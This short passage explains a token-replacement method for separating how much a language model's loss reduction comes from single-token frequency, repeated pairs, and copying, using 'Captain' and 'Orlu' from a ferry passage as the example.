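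Sorting tokens isn't enough for repeated pairs, because unigram counts, bigram counts and copying can all favor the same token. Changing the context can separate some of these contributions. In the ferry passage, one could replace the first two instances of "Captain" with other words and leave "Orlu" in place. "Orlu" would then be just as frequent before the third "Captain", but it would never have followed that word. The resulting increase in loss would measure how much the pair contributed beyond the single token. Replacing the first two instances of "Orlu" as well would show how much the model was still gaining from the name's earlier appearances.
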